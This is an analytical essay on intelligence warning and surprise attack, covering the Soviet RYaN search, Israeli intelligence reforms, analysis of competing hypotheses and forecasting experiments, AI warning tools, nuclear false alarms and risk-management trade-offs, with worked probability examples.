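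Grabo's method sensibly concentrates effort where there is evidence. But most of her examples are wars that broke out, and she does not count the build-ups that did not lead to war. A staff that bases its warnings on capability and probability, and issues them weeks ahead without giving a date, will also issue warnings during many of those build-ups.

### The Soviet search for a nuclear attack

A list of indicators can also produce a self-reinforcing false alarm. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered a worldwide search for the signs, called RYaN after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB sent its London office a list of signs to watch for, including lit windows and parked cars at government buildings at night. It also asked how much blood donors were paid, although British donors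 were unpaid.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and people there took the reports as confirmation. In November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union raised the alert of some aircraft in East Germany and Poland. An American presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

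Like a good warning system, RYaN had indicators chosen in advance and people assigned to watch them. But lit windows are evidence of a coming attack only if they are less common in ordinary weeks than before an attack, and officers looking for them will find some in any week. The reports also all answered the same request, so they were not independent. Nobody was planning an attack, but multiplying the odds from each report would have made one seem nearly certain.

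Such an error was also unusually dangerous. A false alarm in Moscow in 1983 could have led to a pre-emptive strike, whereas one in Israel in May 1973 caused expense and disruption. The Soviet system therefore made nuclear war more likely, although it was meant to protect the country from one.

### One coordinator or several agencies?

Inquiries often find that one agency had too much influence, or that several agencies failed to work together. These findings lead to opposite reforms, one tried in Israel and the other in the United States.

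The Agranat Commission concluded that the dominance of Aman, Israeli military intelligence, was a main cause of the 1973 failure. It recommended an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry, a new analysis unit in the Mossad, and limiting Aman to military questions. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) finds that most of these reforms did not last. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad in 1973, blamed Aman's resistance and the politics of the new government. Two senior ministers, Shimon Peres and Yigal Allon, did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain so much authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not think it was worth a fight.

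Later inquiries also considered who should produce Israel's strategic assessments. A parliamentary team in 2003–04 recommended that the Mossad take over strategic and political intelligence. The Meridor Committee, which reviewed Israel's security doctrine, wanted an intelligence staff to serve the prime minister and cabinet. In 2007 the Winograd Commission, which examined the previous year's war in Lebanon, accepted that no other agency was ready to replace Aman, the military intelligence directorate, and asked it to improve. Other agencies gained some analysts over the years, but Aman kept the main responsibility for strategic assessments.

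In 1973 Aman alone assessed the threat from Egypt and Syria. By 2023 it shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with the Shin Bet, yet both agencies made the same mistake, which makes it hard to blame the 2023 attack on Israel ignoring the Agranat Commission. Roll thinks the 2023 failure was deeper in some respects, because no senior figure had spent months arguing for a different view.

A calculation shows when a second agency helps. It starts with the warning staff from the earlier example, which has a d′ of 2 and warns whenever the evidence is more likely before an attack than in an ordinary week. It then adds a second staff that is equally good and uses entirely independent evidence.

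| When the government acts | Attacks caught | False alarms per 1,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One staff, when it warns | 84% | 159 |
| Two staffs, when either warns | 97% | 292 |
| Two staffs, when both warn | 71% | 25 |

The second staff adds information, but the government still has to choose between more false alarms and more misses. If both staffs read the same intercepts and share the same beliefs, the two lower rows become identical to the first, and the country has paid for another agency for no benefit. Competition therefore helps most when the staffs have different sources and assumptions, which is harder to arrange than creating a new department.

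The United States took the opposite approach in 2004, when Congress created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to coordinate the country's intelligence agencies, a job that had belonged to the director of the CIA. Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote widely on intelligence, objected that the DNI would only add a layer to an already too bureaucratic process. Paul Bracken, a professor at Yale, answered him in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence and Risk Management*.

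Bracken argued that large companies had faced the same problem and created departments to integrate the others. Without such a department, each division judges risk in its own way, and which risks get attention depends on office politics. His example was the insurer AIG, which disbanded a group that oversaw its trade in financial derivatives. This removed some bureaucracy, but one division then ruined a mostly sound company.

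The analogy supports Bracken only if the DNI can stop an agency from acting on its own assumptions, as AIG's reviewers might have stopped a division. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of a book by Richard Betts, Dujmovic (2007) reports that Betts doubted this. Betts thought the DNI was much the same figure as the old director of central intelligence, who could have had more power if presidents had been willing to grant it. He also thought it unclear whether the new office would get authority over the military agencies. Bracken said there was no guarantee that the new office would succeed.

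Neither man could cite results, and the record since then is hard to interpret. American agencies foresaw the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Kabul's fall surprised the US government in 2021, and nobody knows how the old system would have done in either case. AIG is also a poor guide to surprise attacks, because its reviewers could inspect the division's books, while a DNI has to judge a foreign leader's intentions.

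Israel has no equivalent of the DNI. Shmuel Even and Amos Granit, two former Aman officers whom Roll cites, would add a coordinator who would not write national assessments. They think moving the main work to a civilian body would cost too much. The best argument for a coordinator may be that he could decide how to divide collection effort. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of Southern Command warned that Unit 8200 was giving Gaza too little attention, and nobody corrected this. A coordinator with authority over collection could have increased the effort on Gaza, but only if he believed that Gaza was dangerous.

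Roll wants an official commission to reconsider who should write Israel's national estimate, along with its methods, staffing and links to political leaders. He does not call for Aman to lose its role. He blames past inaction mainly on inertia, Aman's opposition and politicians' lack of interest, and a new commission would face the same obstacles.

### Assigning someone to disagree

Israel did keep one reform from the 1970s, a small unit of experienced officers in Aman who act as devil's advocate, arguing against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. The unit can write papers about unlikely but dangerous developments and send them to senior decision-makers, so a department head cannot block them. It uses a few good analysts who might otherwise do ordinary work. The unit still existed in 2023. The army also set up separate red teams shortly before the attack, but they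 mostly agreed with everyone else.

Experiments suggest why assigned dissent has limited effect. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups had a member who really preferred a different option, some used the devil's advocate technique, and some had both or neither. Groups tended to ask for further information that supported their preference, but real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

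One plausible reason is that people can discount an argument when they know the speaker was told to make it. In 1973 Israel also had sincere dissenters, including the heads of naval intelligence and of Northern Command's intelligence, but their views did not reach the top. Giving such people a way to be heard may help more than appointing someone to imitate them. However, the experiment measured what groups read during a short task, with no enemy trying to mislead them, so it is weak evidence of how many attacks either method would help detect.

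Betts suggested a variation in which every major estimate would include the view of a generalist known for exceptional thinking, who would argue that the future might break with the past. Dujmovic points out that the idea is old and that Israel had already used something like it. Because attacks are rare, the generalist's view would nearly always be wrong, and readers may learn to skip it.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

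The American law of 2004 also required analysts to use structured techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with possible explanations across the top and pieces of evidence down the side. In each cell she rates how well the evidence fits the explanation, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent. She then adds up only the negative scores for each explanation, and the one with the least evidence against it ranks first.

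*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows how this rule can favour an explanation with little support. Suppose four of five reports fit explanation A very well and one is highly inconsistent with it, while explanation B has one report slightly in its favour, one slightly against it and three that are neutral. ACH ranks B first because it ignores the strong support for A and compares only the scores for inconsistency, which are −1 for B and −2 for A. The rule resembles the idea that science proceeds by disproving theories, but a single report can hardly ever disprove "Egypt is preparing to attack" in the way that one black swan disproves "all swans are white". ACH also has no step that makes the analyst consider the base rate.

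The experiment in the same paper tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who were 28 years old on average and had about 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took their ACH training first and then used the method. The other half could work as they liked and took the training afterwards. All of them read about an imaginary region with two friendly and two hostile tribes, and estimated the chance that a detained man belonged to each. They knew how common each tribe was, and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

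Unlike most intelligence problems, this task has a right answer. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population, and these shares are the starting probabilities. If the 12 features are independent, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to about 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent. The most likely tribe therefore changes from the largest, which is friendly, to a smaller, hostile one.

The analysts who used ACH were better than those who didn't at judging which features were informative, but their final probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. Both groups tended to give the four tribes probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

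A simple correction after the analysts had finished helped much more. The researchers adjusted each person's figures to obey the rules of probability, then averaged them across people. For example, if an analyst gives four mutually exclusive possibilities 60, 40, 30 and 20 per cent, the smallest adjustment that brings the total to 100 takes 12.5 points off each. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61 per cent. They require no training, but analysts must be willing to give numbers and someone must process them.

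*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the 50 analysts had worked. About 80 per cent of the untrained group had drawn up a table like ACH's without being asked, and most of the trained group had ignored the instruction to count only the evidence against each explanation. The two groups therefore worked in fairly similar ways, which makes a small difference between their results less surprising. The experiment was a weak test of ACH as its inventor designed it, but it is still a fair test of what a training course achieves.

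Earlier research also gives ACH little support. Mandel and colleagues describe most of it as small or badly controlled, and mention a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues in which ACH reduced bias among people who were not analysts but had no effect on analysts. The tribes task supplied all the possible explanations, so it did not test whether ACH helps people think of the right one. That may be the best reason to use ACH, because thinking of the right explanation is often the hard part before a surprise attack. An analyst in 1973 who had to list "Egypt plans a limited war with the weapons it has" as a possible explanation might have read the reports differently, but nobody has tested that.

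### Forecasts with numbers and scores

Numerical forecasting replaces words such as "could" with probabilities, which are scored once the outcome is known. In the largest trial, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, ran a four-year tournament from 2011 with nearly 500 questions about world politics. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. Brief training in probability, working in teams and giving more weight to forecasts from people with good records all improved accuracy. The best forecasters mostly stayed good from one year to the next, so they were not just lucky.

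Professional analysts can also forecast well. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found that the analysts were good at telling what would happen from what would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, so events they called 70 per cent likely, for instance, tended to happen more often than that. Mandel and colleagues reported that moving the forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent removed much of this error.

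That adjustment could do harm when the danger is a rare attack. If it squares the odds, a forecast of 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent, which helps if analysts are too timid. But a forecast of 3 per cent becomes 0.1 per cent, so an analyst who had found good evidence of an attack would have her forecast lowered to the risk in an ordinary week. An adjustment that works for common events should not be applied to rare ones without evidence that analysts are too timid about those as well.

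Scoring has a similar weakness. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which squares the gap between each forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Over 1,000 weeks with one attack, a forecaster who gives a 0.1 per cent chance every week gets a total of 0.999. A second forecaster, who says 20 per cent in ten weeks, including the week of the attack, and 0.1 per cent in all the others, gets 1.001. By this measure the second forecaster does no better than someone who noticed nothing, although a government would gladly have had those ten warnings. A logarithmic score, which gives a heavy penalty when something a forecaster called nearly impossible happens, comes to 7.9 for the first forecaster and 4.6 for the second.

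Some of the skill shown in forecasting tournaments should carry over to warning, because analysts also need to start from base rates, change their minds in small steps and notice when two reports share a source. But most tournament questions specified the event and a deadline. Analysts had no such help with a plan like Hamas's, and they faced an enemy trying to make them believe no attack was coming, a problem election forecasters don't have. Good tournament scores are a reason to trust an analyst's methods, but weaker evidence that she will see the next attack coming.

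### Machine analysis of large amounts of data

Software can watch far more places than people can. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report from an American policy organisation and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, reviewed what AI warning systems could do by April 2025 and found none that could consistently and accurately predict crises or their consequences. Some systems scored a country's risk of instability years ahead, some forecast the outcome of expected events such as elections over weeks or months, and some predicted where attacks or troop movements would occur within days.

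Balakrishnan and colleagues cite two encouraging cases. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted the invasion of Ukraine, and an American military system called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Taliban attacks were frequent, so the system had many examples to learn from and its users could soon check its predictions. The Ukrainian case is harder to judge without a list of the other invasions the company's software predicted. A useful test would be whether it also predicted an invasion in spring 2021, when Russia massed troops on the same border but did not invade.

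The report names two main obstacles to forecasting wars and coups. The first is that these events are rare and researchers have recorded them inconsistently, so a dataset often has only dozens or hundreds of examples. Weather forecasters have more to learn from, because even a cyclone is an extreme form of an ordinary storm. The second obstacle is that a few people make the decision, sometimes on impulse, and may be lying about it. AI models have improved a great deal since April 2025, but a better model still has few past wars to learn from and cannot detect a decision that a leader has not yet made.

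For these reasons, the people Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed saw more promise in tracking the conditions that make conflict likely and in quickly working out what might follow a shock. The report proposes first collecting better data, then running many separate models and having analysts compare the results, and eventually building one large simulation. Data licences would cost $5,000 to $500,000 a year, and at the high end the work would require computing on the scale of the largest commercial AI systems.

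One suggestion in the report is to check whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor or 11 September from what analysts had at the time. This is a poor test for a language model, which has probably been trained on hundreds of accounts of both attacks. It would have the same benefit of hindsight as Fischhoff's students who knew the outcome, and telling it to ignore the outcome would probably not work much better than it did with them. The test also needs documents from quiet periods, because otherwise a model that always predicts disaster would pass.

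The report also says that generative AI is less prone to human biases. It may be less prone to fatigue or pride, but a model trained on an agency's own assessments could learn the agency's conception. If every department then used the same model, the country would have one opinion instead of several. An enemy can also plant false data for the model to find.

AI might be more useful for suggesting possibilities than for ranking them. *Before the Action* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well language models form hypotheses in advance. Its techniques include analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), checks on assumptions, and "Red Hat analysis", in which the analyst reasons from the position of the people involved. A model that reliably proposed explanations nobody had considered would help with what Schelling called a poverty of expectations, but somebody would still have to decide which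 suggestions justified committing soldiers and money.

### Why Betts expected little from reform

Betts argued in 1978 that reforms which fix one fault in an intelligence system often create another or bring back an old one. A more sensitive system produces more false alarms, and leaders who hear many of them take later warnings less seriously. In his 2007 book he listed other trade-offs, between accuracy and speed, between sharing reports and protecting sources, and between experts who know a subject and outsiders who bring a fresh view.

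In 2005 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction recommended that intelligence agencies create more centres to combine analysis from different services. According to Dujmovic, Betts replied that such centres reduce competition between analysts, become large bureaucracies and create new barriers to information. Collecting more intelligence also carries risks. In 1968 North Korea captured the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship.

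Betts also thought that no reform could remove the limits of human memory, perception and imagination, because "cognition cannot be altered by legislation." He expected changes to analysis to bring only marginal gains because, in his view, the policymakers who use intelligence cause failures more often than the analysts who produce it. But a marginal gain may still be worth having. If the warning staff in the earlier example raised its d′ from 2 to 2.2 and kept the same rate of false alarms, it would catch 88 per cent of attacks instead of 84, and so miss about a quarter fewer. Betts's trade-offs apply to an agency that only moves its threshold. They do not rule out gains from better evidence, such as the navy's improved reading of Japanese codes before Midway, or from better arithmetic, such as the correction that cut analysts' errors by 61 per cent.

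Reforms also decay. The Watch Committee ended in 1975, and its successors included a national intelligence officer for warning, a post that the DNI abolished in 2011. Agranat's plan for the Israeli agencies faded within a few years. After a quiet decade, nobody can tell whether a warning staff was vigilant or unnecessary, so it is easy to cut when budgets are tight. Reforms that depend on a special unit or a general mood of alertness are therefore less durable than ones that become routine, such as recording a probability in every estimate.

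### Changing what leaders expect

Some recent proposals leave the agencies much as they are and change how commanders use warning. Copple describes a meeting at which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. After more than 90 minutes, they agreed less than they had at the start. She proposes that planners stop writing plans that depend on such warning, and that forces begin to act on ambiguous evidence, which they would judge by the enemy's posture and readiness for war.

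Her timeline for Ukraine shows how much time this could gain. American and British intelligence warned of an attack about three months ahead. Russian forces then moved from their usual districts towards the border and, days before the invasion, set up field hospitals there, which she counts as tactical warning. Waiting for the hospitals before acting would have left time for little more than final preparations. The American military has begun to replace "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" warning with "warning of war" and "warning of attack". Copple welcomes the change but thinks it still leaves room for wishful thinking.

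Acting earlier means acting on more false alarms. Israel could not have called up its reserves for every Egyptian autumn exercise, and an American force that moved whenever a rival looked ready to attack might keep moving for months. Copple's advice therefore works only if the first steps are cheap enough to repeat. She does not estimate how often her rule would trigger a response or what those responses would cost.

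Shapira wants commanders to help produce the warning. He would extend a technique called the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down what their judgement depends on and test each point. Intelligence officers would also apply it to their commanders' beliefs, such as the belief that a threat of retaliation deters an enemy or that a fence will hold. This addresses a gap, because analysts usually study the enemy but not their own side's plans. Nobody has yet shown that it works, and Shapira acknowledges that it could make the idea of warning too broad and leave it unclear who is responsible for it. Officers may also find it safer to agree with a general's assumptions than to question them.

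In the months before October 2023, Aman and the Shin Bet warned political leaders that Israel's deterrence was weakening. They did not apply the warning specifically to Gaza, and Amit Sa'ar, Aman's head of research, expected an attack from the north. A check that took each enemy in turn would have forced someone to explain why weaker deterrence mattered in Lebanon but not in Gaza. Its effect would probably have been limited, though, because the explanation would have come from people who already believed that Hamas wanted quiet.

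## Can risk management protect where warning fails?

Even a much better warning service will miss some attacks, and the harm then depends on what the attacker can reach. Bracken, Bremmer and Gordon's *Managing Strategic Surprise* (2008) brought specialists in finance, health care and engineering together with intelligence experts to see whether other fields' ways of handling risk would help. Uzi Arad, a former director of intelligence at the Mossad, explains in his chapter on surprise attack, *Intelligence management as risk management* (2008), that surprise stops the victim from using forces that might have contained the attack. It can also cause panic or paralysis among leaders and commanders, which may spread to the whole nation.

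A state can reduce both kinds of harm without predicting the attack, for example by keeping more troops in position and practising what to do when a headquarters stops responding. Paul Bracken, one of the book's editors, draws an encouraging comparison with anaesthesia. In the 1980s anaesthetists had the highest rate of deaths from malpractice of any medical specialty, and they lobbied for laws to protect themselves. In the 1990s they focused on protecting patients instead, partly with equipment that prevented common mistakes, and deaths fell from about 1 in 5,000 cases to 1 in 250,000. But anaesthetists repeat the same procedures many times and soon see which precautions work, and they have no enemy looking for a way round those precautions.

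### Six ways to handle uncertainty

In his article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Bracken counts warning as one of six ways to manage risk, though he acknowledges that other definitions might give five or seven. Warning lets a state prepare for a specific event, as Nimitz did at Midway. The other five can help even when nobody has foreseen the event.

Isolating critical assets means protecting the few things a country cannot do without. Air forces keep their command aircraft well back from the fighting, and intelligence agencies maintain backup sites so that one attack cannot disable the whole system. Such protection is usually expensive. Bracken doubts that hardening shopping centres against terrorists will ever make sense, because the centres have to stay open to the public.

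Smoothing means breaking a large problem into smaller ones. In the Second World War, for example, the United States and Britain gave defeating Germany priority over defeating Japan. Intelligence agencies also have reason to want crises one at a time, because their sensors and analysts have limited capacity.

Agility is the ability to switch quickly to a task nobody planned for. Bracken's example is the military's move to drones and small satellites, which it can launch much sooner than giant satellites that take years to build.

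Alliances spread risk among several countries and bring in more resources. In the first four days of the 1973 war, Israel's leaders pressed the United States for hundreds of tanks and 40 fighter aircraft. But an alliance can rule out other precautions, as when Israel gave up a pre-emptive strike to keep American support.

The sixth way is to shape the environment to make an attack less likely, usually through diplomacy. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, passed on an idea from his talk with Ashraf Marwan, his Egyptian source. Israel could plant a news item showing that it knew the Egyptian plan in detail, which might make Sadat call off the attack.

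A country's agility depends partly on the kind of surprise. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, points out that Israel recovered quickly after October 2023 because its agencies already knew Hamas and Hezbollah intimately, even though they had misjudged what Hamas would do. They knew little about the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that joined the war, and took much longer to respond to them effectively. After Pearl Harbor, the United States similarly needed people who could read Japanese, but its signals intelligence service had employed only one Japanese linguist until 1937, and suspicion of Japanese Americans made recruitment harder. Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, therefore wants agencies to learn something about unlikely enemies in advance. An agency cannot do this for every possible enemy, so it still has to guess which ones matter.

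### Nuclear forces that can survive without warning

Bracken says that Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor was really about a Soviet surprise attack, and that people misread it as a study of how to get better warning. He takes its lesson to be that the American nuclear deterrent had to be able to survive an attack that came without warning. Her husband Albert, who also worked at RAND, had made the case for such a deterrent in print four years earlier.

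In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible. He argued that a country must be able to strike back after an attack in order to deter one, so the number of weapons that would survive matters more than the number it owns. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, even if the ten were kept at separate sites in extremely strong shelters.

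A force meant for retaliation has to clear six hurdles. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, have enough fuel to reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. If four-fifths of the weapons that reached each of the last five hurdles cleared it, only about a third would destroy their targets.

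Wohlstetter also complained that many writers assumed "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", plans that suited American defences better than Soviet interests. They assumed that Soviet bombers would fly over the Arctic and through the American radar line, which would give plenty of warning. He expected the Soviet Union to become able to attack with almost no warning, and thought the United States should plan for that.

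In *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski (2009) credit the Wohlstetters and their colleagues with introducing hardened underground silos for missiles and "fail-safe" procedures for bombers. Under fail-safe, bombers that take off on a warning turn back unless they receive a further order to attack. Silos reduce the damage from a missed warning, while fail-safe makes a false alarm less dangerous because a mistaken take-off wastes fuel but does not start a war.

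The Defense Post (2024) concludes that the nuclear balance was less delicate than Wohlstetter claimed. From 1960 the United States deployed Minuteman missiles in silos and Polaris missiles on submarines, and it soon had a force that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Wohlstetter had thought both missiles promising but doubted they would solve the problem. He overestimated how hard it would be to build a force that could survive an attack, but this was the kind of solution he had asked for.

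### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

A country whose weapons might not survive an attack is under pressure to launch them as soon as its sensors seem to detect one. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet strike. American bombers and missiles went on full alert and an airborne command post took off, according to Kimball (2019). A technician had put a training tape into a NORAD computer, and the system had sent the simulated attack across the nuclear command network. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Radars and satellites showed no missiles, so commanders cancelled the alert.

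Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. In the most serious, on 3 June, Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts. The cause was a failed computer chip. During one of the false alarms, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to report a Soviet missile attack. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates it to November 1979.

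The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

Real attacks are so rare that almost every report of one will be false. Leaders who had to launch at once or lose their weapons would have only minutes to work out whether a report was real, but those whose weapons can survive an attack have time to check other sensors, and can even wait to see whether anything explodes.

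By 1979 the United States had missile submarines that could survive an attack, but its crews still prepared to launch in response to a false alert. The submarines reduced the pressure to act on a false report but did not change the alert procedures for bombers and land-based missiles. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials handled them too complacently.

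### Why vulnerable weapons frighten both sides

Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two countries that both want peace could go to war out of fear. Each worries that the other is about to attack, so it might strike first to avoid being hit. Each also knows that the other is reasoning the same way, which gives it more cause to worry.

When weapons are vulnerable, a country needs to be less sure of an enemy attack before striking first makes sense. Suppose a country would lose 20 in a war if it struck first and 100 if the enemy did. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the chance of an enemy attack. Striking first therefore carries the smaller expected loss once that chance passes 20 per cent, and a week of crisis might be enough to suggest a chance that high. Now suppose the enemy's weapons can survive a first strike. The country would suffer heavy retaliation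 whoever began the war, so it might lose 90 even if it struck first. It would then have to be 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking first made sense.

Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* ends by recommending forces that can survive an attack, as protection against wars that start through accident, false alarm or someone else's mischief. By this reasoning, a country is calmer when its enemy's weapons can survive an attack, so each side has some interest in the other's weapons being safe.

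Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* warns that some defences can backfire. A force that could blunt a badly executed attack but couldn't hit back after a well-executed one may look like preparation for a first strike. Missiles in unprotected sites near the enemy are an example, because they probably wouldn't survive an attack and so couldn't be used to retaliate.

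### Elazar's precautions in 1973

On 5 October 1973, David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, prepared for an attack he did not expect. *Ynetnews' How Israel's generals were taken by 'complete surprise' in 1973* quotes the minutes of his meeting with the generals that day. Zeira told them that Egypt had brought 300 more guns to the canal and that most Soviet ships had left Alexandria, which was very rare. He still rated the likelihood of war "low and even lower than low".

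Elazar agreed that war was unlikely. But he also recognized that Egypt and Syria could attack at short notice and that nobody had proof they would not. He told the generals that they were responsible for the situation and could not behave like commentators, and he put the army on high alert.

Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, calls Elazar's approach clear risk management because he did not let the intelligence estimate decide his precautions. But the precautions were far from enough. According to Even, both Elazar and Dayan failed to assess the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold out until the reserves arrived.

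That risk was large. Elazar told ministers the next morning that regular soldiers made up only a quarter of the army's strength and that calling up the rest would take 24 hours, according to CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010). An alert made the Israeli soldiers readier but did not add to their number. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse* puts the force in the canal outposts at 450 soldiers, with 290 tanks and 44 guns behind them in Sinai. Israeli analysts had counted 1,350 tanks and 2,000 guns on the Egyptian side of the canal and estimated the troops there at 100,000.

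The generals had expected the air force to make up the difference. In April 1973 its commander, Mordechai Hod, had told Elazar that it could hold off any Egyptian bridgehead for 24 hours, according to World Israel News' *The Yom Kippur War*. But Egypt had deployed anti-aircraft missiles to stop the air force from doing this.

Elazar's plan also depended on a warning. He assured the generals that if Egypt and Syria intended a joint attack, "we will still be forewarned", and he left the reserves at home. Israeli radio does not broadcast on Yom Kippur, so to reach them he suggested telephoning households and telling people to turn on the army's station and alert their neighbours.

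When the warning came the next morning, the leaders spent scarce time considering whether it was false. Dayan wanted to call up only 50,000 to 60,000 reservists because he feared that a full mobilisation would look like a decision to start a war. Elazar, who wanted 200,000, answered that people would say so anyway, and that this was acceptable "as long as we win". Meir sided with Elazar. Three hours before the attack, Dayan was still asking when the reservists could go home if nobody opened fire, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chief of Staff's diary details dramatic discussions before Yom Kippur War*.

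The reserves were not ready for a sudden call-up either. Ynetnews reports that the emergency depots meant to supply them were nearly empty. The Agranat Commission also found that the regular army had no proper plan for stopping an all-out attack without the reserves. After the war, Elazar said that calling up the reserves 24 or 48 hours earlier would undoubtedly have changed the war's course, according to JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*.

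Elazar was right not to rely on the estimate of Egypt's intentions, but he relied on an equally mistaken estimate of his own army's strength. Risk management can therefore rest on a mistaken assumption, just as warning can. Assumptions about one's own army are easier to test, because an army can count what is in its depots at any time but may never find out what a foreign president has decided.

### How much is protection worth?

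Officials often told members of Bracken's project that they had taken "a calculated risk", but nobody ever produced the calculations, which the members always asked to see.

The running example allows a rough one. An attack comes in one week of every 1,000, and a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, a country with no warning staff loses 1,000 once in 1,000 weeks, or 1 a week on average. A staff with a d′ of 2 and the best threshold misses 15.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 15.9 per cent of ordinary weeks. The average loss per week is then

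**(0.001 × 0.159 × 1,000) + (0.999 × 0.159 × 1) ≈ 0.32**

The country can reduce this loss by improving the evidence, limiting the damage from a missed attack, or making false alarms less harmful. In the table, the staff adjusts its threshold to suit each change. The last column shows what happens if the attacker then halves d′ by disguising his preparations without the staff noticing.

| Change | Attacks caught | False alarms per 1,000 weeks | Average weekly loss | Weekly loss after the attacker halves d′ |
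|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 159 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Raise d′ from 2 to 2.5 | 89% | 106 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Halve the damage from a miss | 74% | 89 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Halve the cost of a false alarm | 91% | 257 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Each change cuts the loss by about a third. Halving the damage lets the staff wait for stronger evidence, so it misses more attacks, but the country is still safer.

The main difference is in the last column. Better evidence helps little once the attacker has learned to disguise his preparations, but a shelter or a full depot still works. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of protection, because an attacker can also look for ways around a shelter.

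The table leaves out what each change would cost, which could reverse the ranking. Halving the damage saves about 0.1 a week, roughly the cost of five false alarms a year, so the country should spend no more than that on it. The calculation also leaves out some benefits of protection. Strong defences may deter an attack altogether, and they reduce the damage from attacks that the staff does detect.

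Bracken advises that where warning is likely to be poor, any extra money should go to the other methods. The example supports spending on protection, but not giving up on warning, because the warning staff alone cuts the average loss from 1 to 0.32. A country without that staff would need defences that prevented 68 per cent of the damage to do as well.

### Israel's turn to standing readiness

On 4 October 2026 the Israeli army announced that it had finished its investigations into the 7 October attack. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, said the army was now building its strategy around readiness for a surprise war, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). He wants wider "security margins" and a larger army. He called the army's size Israel's "strategic depth" because the country has little territory in which to retreat and regroup.

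This reverses Ben-Gurion's decision to rely on a small standing force, and it goes further than the minimum level of preparedness that Gat recommended.

More troops on alert near Gaza at dawn, or a reserve close enough to arrive quickly, would have helped Israel when Hamas attacked in 2023. A larger army alone would not have prevented the disaster. Israel already had far more soldiers than the several thousand fighters Hamas sent across the border, but only 671 were on duty in the Gaza Division that morning. Extra brigades in the north or at home would have made little difference in the first hours.

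Such troops are expensive to keep in place. Stationing an extra 10,000 soldiers on a border all year takes 3.65 million days of service. Calling up 200,000 reservists, the number Elazar wanted in 1973, takes 1.4 million days if they serve for a week. The permanent guard therefore uses as much labour as two or three false alarms a year, not counting housing, equipment or the work the soldiers would otherwise have done. By the figures in the running example, the guard would be well worth keeping if it halved the damage from a missed attack, but not if it cut the damage by only a tenth.

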